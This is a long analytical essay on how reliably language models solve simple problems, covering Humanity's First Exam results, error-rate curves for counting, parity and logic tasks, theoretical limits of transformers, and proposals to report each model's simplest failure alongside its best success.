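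Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling, what it can do in at least one of several attempts, from its floor, what it does every time. They measure the ceiling with pass@4 and the floor with all-of-4, and extend both measures from single questions to whole families. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a family counts towards the floor only if all 16 answers are right, four for each of its four questions.

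The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their ceiling was 100%, and their floor averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest floor, at 92.4%. Faisal reports floors of 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest model had a floor of 18.6%, although its ceiling was also close to 100%.

The leading models' mistakes are concentrated in a few families. GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978^16), but it does so in 92.4%.

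Lucky guesses on counting questions may raise the weaker models' ceilings, but they hardly matter for models that are right 97% of the time on a single try.

#### Pictures and extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The two largest groups are misjudged positions, directions and paths, which make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, which make up 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

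Pictures also appear in most of the exam's questions, 316 of 544. Even if all the remaining errors were on text questions, the error rate would be about twice as high on picture questions as on text questions, so the weakness is real but smaller than the 73% suggests. Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. That makes sense if the model misreads the picture at the start, since longer reasoning from the wrong colours still leads to the wrong answer.

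The generators described so far produce only text, so none of them could have found these failures. A generator could draw pictures of mugs, and increasing the number of mugs would show how many a model can count. But a program that draws simple shapes would leave out much of what makes photographs hard to read, such as objects that partly hide one another.

#### Choosing questions that a model has already failed

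Kelly and colleagues derived a list of basic skills from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new seed questions for each skill. To be accepted, a question had to be simple to explain and easy for a person without special knowledge, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They selected the questions in May and June 2026.

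The rule keeps the exam from filling up with questions that every model gets right, but it also means that the average floor of 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliably the leading models answer easy questions in general. Suppose researchers write a thousand easy questions and at least one model slips on a hundred of them. The models will look far less reliable on those hundred than on the full thousand. To estimate the general rate, one would also need to know how many questions the rule rejected.

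The rule can admit questions that aren't weak points. Five models tried each question four times, which gave 20 chances for a mistake. If every model had a 1% chance of a mistake on each attempt, the question would still have an 18% chance of being admitted. Later models would probably do better on such questions even if they were no more reliable, because the mistakes that got the questions admitted were partly bad luck. The five models are also at a disadvantage on the finished exam, because the seeds include questions they had already gotten wrong.

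Faisal reports that a separate filter kept only seed questions that at least three of four human raters answered correctly. This favoured people, but the raters still averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' 96% to 98%. If a person's mistakes were random, 90.8% would give a floor of about 21%. People's mistakes probably cluster too, so their true floor would be higher. Even so, a model's floor of 86% can't be compared with a person's score on one attempt. The exam is therefore poor evidence that people are more reliable than the best models on these questions.

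Like the unpuzzles, the exam is a finite set that people have to write and check. Google keeps 432 of its questions private to limit contamination. According to Rojas, Google is also running a public contest until December 15, 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. The winning questions are expected to help shape future versions. A model's score could then fall between versions just because the questions are newer, whereas a generator with the same settings will produce the same kind of problems next year.

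## What the size settings change and why accuracy falls

Rewording a short question can make a model fail without adding any work. Raising a generator's size settings adds work, but it usually also adds other things, such as text to search or possible answers to try, so a failure curve alone doesn't show why accuracy fell.

### What each setting enlarges

In the table, "state" means the information a solver carries from one step to the next, such as a running count or the positions of the disks in Tower of Hanoi. "Irrelevant matter" includes any part of a formula that can't affect whether the formula is true.

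| Setting | Steps | State | Text to search | Irrelevant matter | Unfamiliar symbols | Candidate solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph length, in word counting | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Number of words to count | yes | yes | | | | |
| Length of a list of one repeated symbol | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Length of a parity string | yes | | yes | | | |
| Depth of a logic formula | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
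| Random strings as names in a formula | | | yes | | yes | |
| Depth of a word problem's proof | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Irrelevant people and filler sentences | | | yes | yes | | |
| Number of cities on the travel map | | | yes | yes | | yes |
| Number of cities to visit | yes | yes | | | | yes |
| Number of disks, in Tower of Hanoi | yes | yes | | | | |
| Number of variables, in 3-SAT | yes | yes | yes | | | yes |

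Every setting enlarges at least two of the six. Parity is the closest to a pure test of length, because its state is a single digit (odd or even so far) no matter how long the string is.

Researchers can separate two causes by holding one fixed. When Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of items, the reasoning models made most of their errors where the chains of statements were longest, even though the lists there were fairly short. For these models, chain length evidently mattered more than the amount of text.

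### The curve for a constant error rate

The simplest explanation for a falling curve is that small mistakes add up. Suppose that a task takes n steps, that a model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and that one mistake spoils the answer. The model gets the first step right with probability 1 − e and the first two with probability (1 − e)². For the whole task,

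accuracy = (1 − e)^n.

If a model has a chance e of making a mistake on each step, its accuracy falls to one half at about 0.69/e steps, which is 693 steps for a model that makes one mistake in a thousand steps. METR's time horizon is also defined by the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

On this curve, accuracy falls from the first step and is down to 71% at half of the half-length (347 steps in the example). It drops from 80% to 20% between 223 and 1,609 steps, a range exactly twice as long as the half-length.

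The same curve can look like a sudden collapse if the size setting measures something other than the number of steps. In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the accuracy. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size would solve about 81% with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 18% and 3%. To test the explanation, researchers need to plot accuracy against steps instead of disks.

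### Errors that depend on one another

Self-correction stretches the accuracy curve over more steps without changing its shape. If a model finds and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate drops to a tenth of what it was, and the half-length in the example grows from 693 steps to about 6,930. This assumes that the model is equally likely to catch every mistake.

The shape of the accuracy curve changes if some instances are harder than others. If the error rate is 1% per step on half of the instances and 0.1% on the rest, accuracy falls to 64% by 100 steps but is still 25% at 700, because almost all the successes at that length come from the easier half. A constant error rate that gave 64% at 100 steps would leave only 4% at 700.

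Hard steps affect accuracy as much as hard instances do. If a task has a few error-prone steps, like those Pushkin and Abbé found in Checker Jumping, accuracy depends mainly on how many of them an instance contains.

The error rate may also rise as a task goes on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this by having models keep a running total. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total, so it needed no plan and no outside knowledge. Five of the seven models in the main test got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning. The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which wouldn't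 happen if the error rate were constant.

To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all the earlier answers were right, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation alone lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters did almost perfectly under the same conditions. When some of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in the largest models. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

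This effect is of limited use in explaining failure curves. Sinha and colleagues count a task as failed from its first mistake, and a model can't be misled by its own mistakes before it makes one, so something else, such as the growing text, has to cause any rise in the error rate under that rule. Errors that lead to more errors do the most damage in tasks where a model could otherwise recover.

### Which curves can tell the explanations apart

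*A model of errors in transformers* proposes a curve with a flat start. Nearly all language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to decide which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The paper supposes that attention is always slightly inaccurate and that the inaccuracies add up over a long input. The model writes a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers: r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to

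accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²)),

where c is the length of the task.

A third possibility is a limited store, which works until it is full and then fails. The table compares the three possibilities, with each accuracy curve set to reach 50% at a length of 120. For the limited store, accuracy falls from 80% to 20% as the length increases by 12.

| Length | Constant error rate | Noise with a threshold (q = 2) | Limited store |
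|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| 100 | 56% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 120 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 42% | 36% | nearly 0% |
| 200 | 31% | 22% | 0% |
| 400 | 10% | 6% | 0% |

When models count one repeated symbol, accuracy seems to fall as in the last column. Dai and Fan measured the range of lengths over which it fell from 80% to 20%. This range was typically a tenth of the counting capacity, but varied from 5% to 43% across nine models. GPT-5.4's accuracy was at least 80% at 205 letters and at most 20% at 216. With a constant error rate and the same half-length, that drop would have been spread over about 420 letters, and even on the threshold curve with q = 2 it would have been spread over about 230.

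The true drops may be even sharper than they appear. Dai and Fan averaged the results at each length with those up to five lengths away, which alone would make a drop from one length to the next look about 7 lengths wide. The narrowest drops they found were 9 lengths wide.

GPT-5's results are another reason to doubt that ordinary slips cause the counting failure. Sinha and colleagues found that, with reasoning on, it could add as many as 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, it would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps. At that rate it should count 101 letters correctly 99% of the time, but its counting capacity is only 101.

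An abrupt failure suggests that a model has a limited store but doesn't prove it. The model might instead have learned to count only as far as the lists in its training data usually go, or it might start to skip blocks, as Gemini 3.7 Flash does when its answer is exactly 100 too low. Dai and Fan also caution that the formula they use to locate the capacity assumes two levels of accuracy, so the evidence for a sudden drop comes from the repeated measurements rather than from a good fit.

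Other repetitive tasks look more like the middle column. *A model of errors in transformers* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, including reversing a list, multiplication and the first moves of Tower of Hanoi, usually with 200 instances at each size. It reports that the formula for a constant error rate fits poorly, whereas its own formula fits nearly every curve. Some of the improvement comes simply from its formula having two adjustable numbers instead of one. The fit is about as good if the inaccuracies are independent of one another, but q then has to be larger. The curves are therefore stronger evidence for a flat start than for any particular account of the noise.

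The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added two long numbers and its accuracy varied erratically with their length. When the prompt made the model split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, the formula fitted again. The model had probably been using different methods for different lengths, which a formula that assumes a single method can't describe.

The exponential decline that Laber and colleagues found is close to the first column, but it levels off, as it would if a model sometimes guessed right. So no single curve fits all the tasks and models.

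Most of the other published curves are too coarse to help. Apple's puzzle experiment had 25 attempts at each size, which leaves a margin of error of up to 20 percentage points. Malek and colleagues tested most of their tasks at only two or three sizes, with even fewer instances.

Even their test of formula evaluation, with 60 formulas at each depth, is too small to show whether a model's error rate per step rises with formula length. An average formula at depth 12 is nearly five times as long as one at depth 8. o1 scored 73% at depth 8. If it guessed among the four options whenever it made an error, it must have evaluated 64% of the formulas without one. At a constant error rate per step, that share would fall to about 11% at depth 12, for a score of 34% with lucky guesses included. o1 actually scored 35%. The same calculation for o3 predicts 72%, far above its actual 45%, which would fit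 an error rate that rises with length. But o3's true accuracy at depth 8 could easily have been 87% instead of the measured 93%. The prediction would then be 55%, which is within the margin of error of 45%.

### Long text, shortcuts and copying

Malek and colleagues list several causes of failure besides accumulated errors. They base the list mostly on reading the models' answers and seeing which settings lowered the scores, so the evidence is stronger for some causes than for others.

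There is strong evidence that irrelevant material lowers accuracy. Models do worse on a word problem when it includes filler sentences, even though the filler isn't needed to solve it. Dai and Fan saw a similar effect when models had to count one symbol in a list that also contained others. Six downloadable models, answering immediately, were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily when every symbol was the same. In all six, the activations still contained separate signals for the count and the length of the list. For three of the models, a simple readout of the activations gave the exact count more often than the model did.

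Outdated facts may also lower accuracy. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on "proactive interference", in which earlier information interferes with newer information. It affects language models much more than people. In a word problem, a model might use the number of apples someone had before a gift instead of after it. Longer stories contain more outdated numbers, but the published word-problem scores don't show how many errors come from them.

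Shortcuts and guesses work better on small instances. In the travel task, models often gave up after trying a few routes. If only one connected route fits the budget, three random tries will find it about 14% of the time in the smallest instances, which have about 21 connected routes, and almost never in the largest, which have about 104,000. Accuracy therefore falls as the number of routes grows, even if the model makes no arithmetic mistakes.

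In the logic tasks, models took shortcuts by looking for quick ways to rule out options. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on one long formula, wrote that it suspected an error in the question, and answered A anyway. On another, it misread two different options as identical, assumed a typo, and picked one of them. Both answers count as logic errors in the scores, although the model hadn't finished evaluating the first formula and had misread the options for the second.

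Misreadings like that are close to copying errors. Malek and colleagues describe two kinds. When a formula has fewer distinct symbols, more of its parts look alike, so a model can confuse them. When the names are random 20-character strings, models shorten them to single letters and can mix them up. The scores don't support the explanation about fewer symbols well, since five of the seven models did slightly better at depth 12 with 8 symbols than with 16.

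An experiment with labels gives better evidence that models lose track of digits' positions. *A model of errors in transformers* had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 352 became 3x² + 5x + 2 and each digit had a label for its position. Flash did better with this prompt than either Flash or the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did with ordinary numbers. But the prompt also prescribed a method, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

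The evidence that unfamiliar symbols lower accuracy is mixed. Random names hurt some models on long formulas, but not Gemini 2.0 Flash. Random names also take up more tokens than familiar ones, which makes the text longer and gives the model more chances to miscopy. Rare single-token words would better isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Some limits follow from the design of a transformer. It processes text through a fixed number of layers, so when it must answer immediately, all the work has to fit into those layers, however long the problem is.

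*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studtypes whether a single pass is enough to count how often a given word occurs in a text. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, whose length is called the embedding dimension. If the dimension is at least as large as the vocabulary, each word can have its own direction, and attention can combine the words into a tally with a separate entry for each. With a larger vocabulary, the directions overlap, so occurrences of one word also change the counts of others. Once the vocabulary is at least twice the dimension, the error on some texts grows at least as fast as the square root of their length.

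The model can avoid this interference by attending only to the words that match. But attention works with proportions, so a word that occurs 20 times produces a signal proportional to 1/20. To turn such fractions back into exact counts, the model needs an internal layer whose width grows in proportion to the length of the text, and in a model of fixed size that layer will be too narrow once the text is long enough.

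Tests on existing models fit this account. Gemini and Gemma models counted well when a sequence contained only two different symbols, but their accuracy fell as the number of different symbols grew, regardless of sequence length.

This theory applies much more to counting words in a paragraph than to counting identical letters in a list. A list such as "a, a, a" contains very few kinds of token, so interference between words can't explain why the count fails. Dai and Fan point out that no theoretical result predicts or rules out counting to any particular length.

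Parity has a clearer limit. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each attention unit looks at a single position. It proves that the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so the model has to take every digit into account. Writing down the parity after each digit is enough, because each step needs only the previous result and the next digit. For 11000, the written steps are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the last is the answer.

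Written steps also make the method easier to learn. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyses a one-layer transformer trained to find the parity of certain digits in a string. Training on final answers alone takes a great many updates. A single update is enough if the training also covers the intermediate parities and the model receives the correct previous steps as it goes. Without being given those steps, the model can still learn efficiently if it checks its own intermediate steps.

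Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion about a trained model's error on strings it has not seen. Their upper limit on that error grows exponentially with the length of the string when the model answers in one pass, but only linearly when it writes out steps. An upper limit doesn't prove that learning to answer in one pass must fail. The result also assumes that training finds a solution at least as simple and stable as the one they construct by hand.

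None of these results means that GPT-5.2 had to fail at parity on a string of five digits. There are only 32 such strings, so a model could memorize them all.

The limits measured without written steps are still low. Sinha and colleagues also gave models several dictionary words in one turn and measured the most words whose values they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, none of the models tested managed more than six, not even DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Among reasoning models, R1 passed 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432.

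The limit of six applies to those models in 2025 and isn't set by theory. In principle, a transformer could look up all the numbers at once and add them in parallel. Tracking objects that swap places is harder to do in parallel because the order of the swaps matters. When Gemma 4 26B answered such questions immediately, it began to fail at three swaps, although it could still report the latest swap correctly.

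Writing out steps helps far less with counting identical letters, where a model easily loses its place. As *A model of errors in transformers* notes, the proofs that a transformer can carry out any computation depend on exact information about each token's position. Existing models don't seem to use this information reliably when the tokens are all alike.

### Difficult or only tedious

Malek and colleagues claim that larger problems are only more tedious. This is fair for word counting, parity and formula evaluation, because the method stays the same at every size and a person can write down the state instead of remembering it. It is also fair for Tower of Hanoi if the person knows the rule for each move.

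The claim is less fair for settings that multiply the number of candidate solutions, such as the number of cities in the travel task. In random 3-SAT, adding clauses beyond the hard region that Zhang and colleagues tested even makes a formula easier for a conventional solver, though the formula gets longer.

Whether a task is merely tedious also depends on what the solver may use. In Dai and Fan's counting task, a person who can cross off letters has an advantage over any model. A fairer comparison would let people take notes on a separate sheet but not mark the list or point at it.

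Human data could settle much of this. People would solve the same instances as the models, at several sizes and without a time limit, while researchers recorded how long they took and where they made their first mistake. If larger instances are only more tedious, the time should grow in proportion to the number of steps, and the mistake rate per step should stay about the same. If they are more difficult, people should take longer per step or start to fail however long they have. Sinha and colleagues say that people usually improve with practice, but they don't measure it, and people also get tired.

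For long formulas, the answer depends on how often a careful person makes mistakes. At depth 12, with about 180 operations per assignment, someone who makes one mistake in 1,000 operations would evaluate a single assignment correctly 84% of the time, while someone who makes one in 200 would do so only 41% of the time. Testing people on as few as 20 formulas could distinguish these two error rates. After allowing for guesses, o1's score at that depth corresponds to roughly one mistake in 90 operations, though the margin of error is wide. If people made mistakes nearly that often, the low scores at depth 12 would show only that the formulas are too long to evaluate by hand.

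## Whether to judge a model by the simplest problem it fails

A model's failure on a long formula is surprising only if people would find the same formula easy. That condition also applies to a proposal Malek and colleagues draw from their results. They suggest, in one sentence near the end of their paper, that evaluations of language models should cover "the simplest problem they struggle with" as well as the hardest one they can solve.

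The proposal keeps the usual results and adds one. For o1, a usual result on hard problems might be OpenAI's statement that the model would place among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifying contest for the national mathematics olympiad. The added result, on an easy problem, might be its accuracy of less than 40% at counting three or more words in a text of about 2,000 words.

Ranking models by their simplest failure alone, which Malek and colleagues don't defend, would discard too much information. Three successive Claude Opus models, for example, got better at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles while their counting capacity fell, so a ranking by counting capacity alone would hide that improvement.

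Both views need definitions of "struggle" and "simplest" before anyone can use them. Struggling with a problem could mean getting it wrong once, more than half the time, or on all of five attempts. A threshold can settle that, but "simplest" is harder to define.

### Which problems count as simple

Within one generator, the size setting gives a rough order, so a parity string of five digits comes before one of six. The order is only rough because a generator's settings can interact in complex ways, as *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic et al., 2026) points out, and because two instances of the same size can need different kinds of work. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) tested Llama3-70B on logic formulas of sizes at which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The model was right on 53% of the formulas that had a solution and 16% of those that had none. Proving that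 a formula has no solution means ruling out every assignment, while a single working assignment is enough to prove that it has one.

Researchers can't use size settings to compare problems from different generators, because five digits in a parity problem and five cities on a map have no common unit. They could instead compare the number of steps in a solution, the length of the problem's text, the time a person needs or the share of people who fail. These measures can rank the same two problems differently. For example, the original chameleon puzzle, with 13, 15 and 17 chameleons, has a shorter text than the task of counting three given words in a 200-word paragraph, but more people would probably fail it.

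| Measure | Chameleon puzzle | Word count | Simpler problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size setting | none | 3 words, 200-word text | no comparison possible |
| Steps in a written solution | about 5 | 600 comparisons | puzzle |
| Length of the text | 43 words | over 200 words | puzzle |
| Time for someone who knows the method | perhaps a minute | just under two minutes | puzzle, narrowly |
| Share of people who would fail | probably most, if they have to prove the answer | probably few | word count |

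The last two rows are estimates, since Malek and colleagues didn't test people on either problem.

GPT-4o solved 75% of the famous puzzles in the set that includes this one. With five attempts at each paragraph, it counted three words correctly in only half of the paragraphs of 150 to 400 words. These scores are surprising if we measure simplicity by how often people succeed, because GPT-4o then solved hard problems and failed easy ones. If we measure it by the number of steps, GPT-4o did better on the simpler problems, as one would expect.

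The disagreement extends beyond these two problems. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that several reasonable definitions of difficulty hardly correlate with one another, though they still help predict how language models perform.

People and models also differ in which problems are hard for them. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit", but the models missed each word 98% of the time. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examined models that score children's short written answers and found that they did not reliably do well on the questions where human raters agreed. However, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds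 of sentence by difficulty and found that larger models' rankings were generally closer to the human one. Human difficulty is a partial guide to difficulty for models, and it may become a better one as models grow.

The share of people who fail a problem is the most suitable measure of its simplicity for this proposal, because a model's failure on a simple problem is notable mainly when people would not have failed it. But this measure is expensive, because it requires testing people on every task at several sizes.

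Models' results can't be used to judge how simple a problem is. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each question's difficulty from which models answer it successfully. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing models on mathematics that people can no longer fully check. But a question that every model fails counts as difficult on such a scale, even if a child could answer it, so the scale would hide the failures that matter most here.

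Asking the models to rate difficulty doesn't work either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They identified the very hardest tasks, but their other ratings barely matched their own success rates.

### General scales of ability

Comparing how simple problems are across different kinds of task requires a shared scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduces 18 scales. Each has a written guide that describes one kind of demand at levels from 0 (absent) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is (Atypicality) and how much work it takes (Volume). A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions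 from 63 existing tasks.

A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Comparing a question's demands with the model's abilities helps predict whether the model will answer it correctly. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. A predictor that used the ratings did better than ones trained on the questions' text, especially on new kinds of task.

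Volume is the scale closest to tedium. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which applies the scales to 21 models, explains that each step up in Volume above the lowest levels means ten times as much work for a competent person. Level 5 means at least 16 hours of work.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. The exercise is harder to get right than a single addition, but it requires no more mathematical ability. They call this amalgamation, and warn that it makes models look less able than they are. The word-counting task does the same thing by requiring six counts and giving no credit for five correct ones.

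The scales also make it possible to test the claim that larger instances are tedious but not difficult. If the claim is right, raising a size setting should raise the rating for Volume and leave the ratings for reasoning and knowledge unchanged. Counting words in longer paragraphs would probably pass this test. Adding cities to the travel task might not, because the solver also has to plan a larger search.

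However, 18 scales don't put questions in a single order. Suppose a model fails three questions, and their ratings for reasoning and Volume are (4, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The question rated (2, 3) can't be the simplest, because (1, 2) is lower on both scales. But (1, 2) is lower than (4, 0) for reasoning and higher for Volume, so neither is simpler than the other. The model therefore has two simplest failures, and an accurate report would list both. Picking one would require deciding how many hours of easy work equal one level of reasoning, which the scales don't specify.

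An ability score can't replace the list of failures, because it gives the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. A model could have a high score and still fail one in twenty of the easiest questions. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* recommends adding measures of reliability for this reason. It also notes that the current set has no questions rated above 5, no pictures and no tools, and that none of the 21 models is Anthropic's. The missing top levels hardly matter for finding simple failures, but the lack of pictures does, because many of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam came from misreading pictures.

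### Three premises

The case for reporting simple failures has three premises: success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones, people tend to assume that it does, and small failures matter in practice.

The first premise has the most support. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. It rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people that survey respondents expected to fail it. Accuracy fell as this expected difficulty rose, but almost no model had a range of easy questions on which it made no errors. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions of any task.

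Some of those "easiest" questions may still be hard for most people, since the three geography questions that the paper prints as examples all have an expected human failure rate above 91%. The results for addition and anagrams are more convincing because those tasks include very small instances.

All 32 models date from 2023 or earlier. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large Llama model. The collection shows that the failures persisted, but not how common they were. Much newer models still have gaps, but smaller ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's floor of 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam means it made at least one mistake in about one in thirteen families of easy questions.

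The evidence for the second premise is less direct. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues ran two studies with people. In one, people judged how difficult the questions were, and their expectations matched simple measures such as the number of carries in a sum. In the other, people saw the models' answers and judged whether they were correct. They accepted too many wrong answers at nearly every level of difficulty. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where an answer is quick to check.

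These results show that people can't be relied on to catch a model's mistakes, even on questions they consider easy. Neither study tested the premise directly by showing people a model solving a hard problem and then asking them to predict how it would do on an easy one. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues do give a plausible argument for it. The earliest models failed at almost every sum, so nobody used them as calculators. Once a model can add 50-digit numbers, people start to trust it, and a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" surprises them.

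Newer models in the study also gave less warning of failure. Older ones often avoided a question or wrote something that wasn't an answer, whereas GPT-4 nearly always gave an answer, right or wrong. Models didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, so users couldn't take a confident reply as a sign that the model could handle the question.

As for the third premise, large tasks contain many easy steps, and a mistake in one of them can spoil the result. In a practical example, *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each as tools for automating medical assessment. Several made no mistakes in the runs they completed but failed completely in another, so a single run could have ranked them among the best.

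But many simple failures never come up in real work, and a model may detect and correct those that do. Whether it detects them could depend on how easy the problem looks. In *Wrong and More Confident*, adding a misleading detail lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, with the largest drops on tasks that the model had rated as easy. A model that checks its work only on problems that seem hard would miss these errors, but the experiment didn't test how models choose what to check.

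The first premise is enough to justify reporting both results, because if a model's hardest success doesn't determine its simplest failure, reporting the simplest failure adds information. The other premises make that information more important. Ranking models by their simplest failure alone would need a further premise, that the hardest success adds no information once the simplest failure is known. The Claude Opus results contradict that premise.

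### Everyone fails at some size

A person or model that makes occasional mistakes will fail once a problem is long enough, and a generator can almost always produce a problem that long. It is therefore unsurprising to find that a model fails some generated problem.

The size of the problem a model fails can be informative. GPT-5.2's wrong answer on the parity of 11000 is informative because almost anyone can see that two of the five digits are ones. A wrong answer on a formula with 156 symbols might not be, since many people would get it wrong too. The objection is much weaker if researchers publish human results at the same size, with the same time and aids for people and models, because the claim that a problem is simple then rests on more than their opinion.

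### One slip can set the minimum

The smallest size at which a model is seen to fail also depends on how many instances a researcher tests at each size. Suppose a model fails one instance in a thousand, whatever the size, and the researcher tests sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on until the first mistake. With 20 instances at each size, the model has an even chance of reaching about size 35 before it fails. With 100, that size drops to about 7, and with 1,000 the model will probably fail at size 1.

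If laboratories competed on the size of the simplest problem their models fail, the least thorough tester would publish the best result. This is a serious problem for ranking models by their simplest failure alone, but a smaller one for reporting both results, because the report can include the number of instances tested and an accuracy threshold. A larger test makes the estimate of "the smallest size at which accuracy drops below 90%" more precise without systematically lowering it.

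Repeating the failed instance also helps. A model that gets a problem wrong once and then right nine times has made a slip, whereas one that fails all ten times has a stable weakness, like GPT-4's on some versions of the Alice question. The word "struggle" fits the stable weakness much better. Sato's zero-error horizon treats both alike by design.

Models that look similar on one attempt can also differ more clearly over several. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with reliable@10, a stricter score based on ten closely related prompts. On instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 dropped from 96% to 88% and Qwen3-32B from 83% to 40%, so the gap between them grew from 13 points to 48.

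### Artificial tasks and tools

Few people need a model to count identical letters. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions mistakes on more natural questions, such as suggesting that someone walk to a nearby car wash to get their car cleaned. It argues that such "gotchas" are getting harder to find and probably have little practical importance, because a model that runs into one during a larger task is likely to catch its mistake. It presents this as a suspicion and doesn't test it.

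The Claude Opus models got much better at long tasks without getting any better at counting, so simple failures seem only loosely related to performance on real work. A simple failure is therefore a poor way to predict how well a model will do a job.

A simple problem that a model fails can still help to explain why it failed at the job. Epoch AI defends reasoning tests because AI systems fail at some practical tasks, and a test of the whole task seldom shows which part went wrong. The best generator for this purpose imitates part of the work. Someone who wants a model to check invoices could find a simple, relevant failure by generating invoices with more and more lines until the model gets the totals wrong.

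Many of the simplest failures disappear when models can use tools, as most did in the sorting task of Guo and colleagues, but models may instead make errors when passing information to the tool. Results with and without tools are both worth reporting. Those without tools apply when a model answers directly, as it does in many chats, and those with tools apply to an agent that can run code. A single ranking would have to be based on one of these conditions, and the choice could change the order of the models.

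### Best cases and worst cases

Forecasting dangerous capabilities requires evidence of the most a model can do, rather than the simplest problem it fails. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that a pressing goal of testing is to find this upper limit for AI agents given enough resources. What agents can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be common, and finding it early gives governments and companies time to prepare. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving agents a few long real-world tasks, letting people help with incidental obstacles, and closely reading the records of what the agents did.

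In their own trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with only one avoidable intervention by a person. The run cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that app stores should prepare for large numbers of automated submissions.

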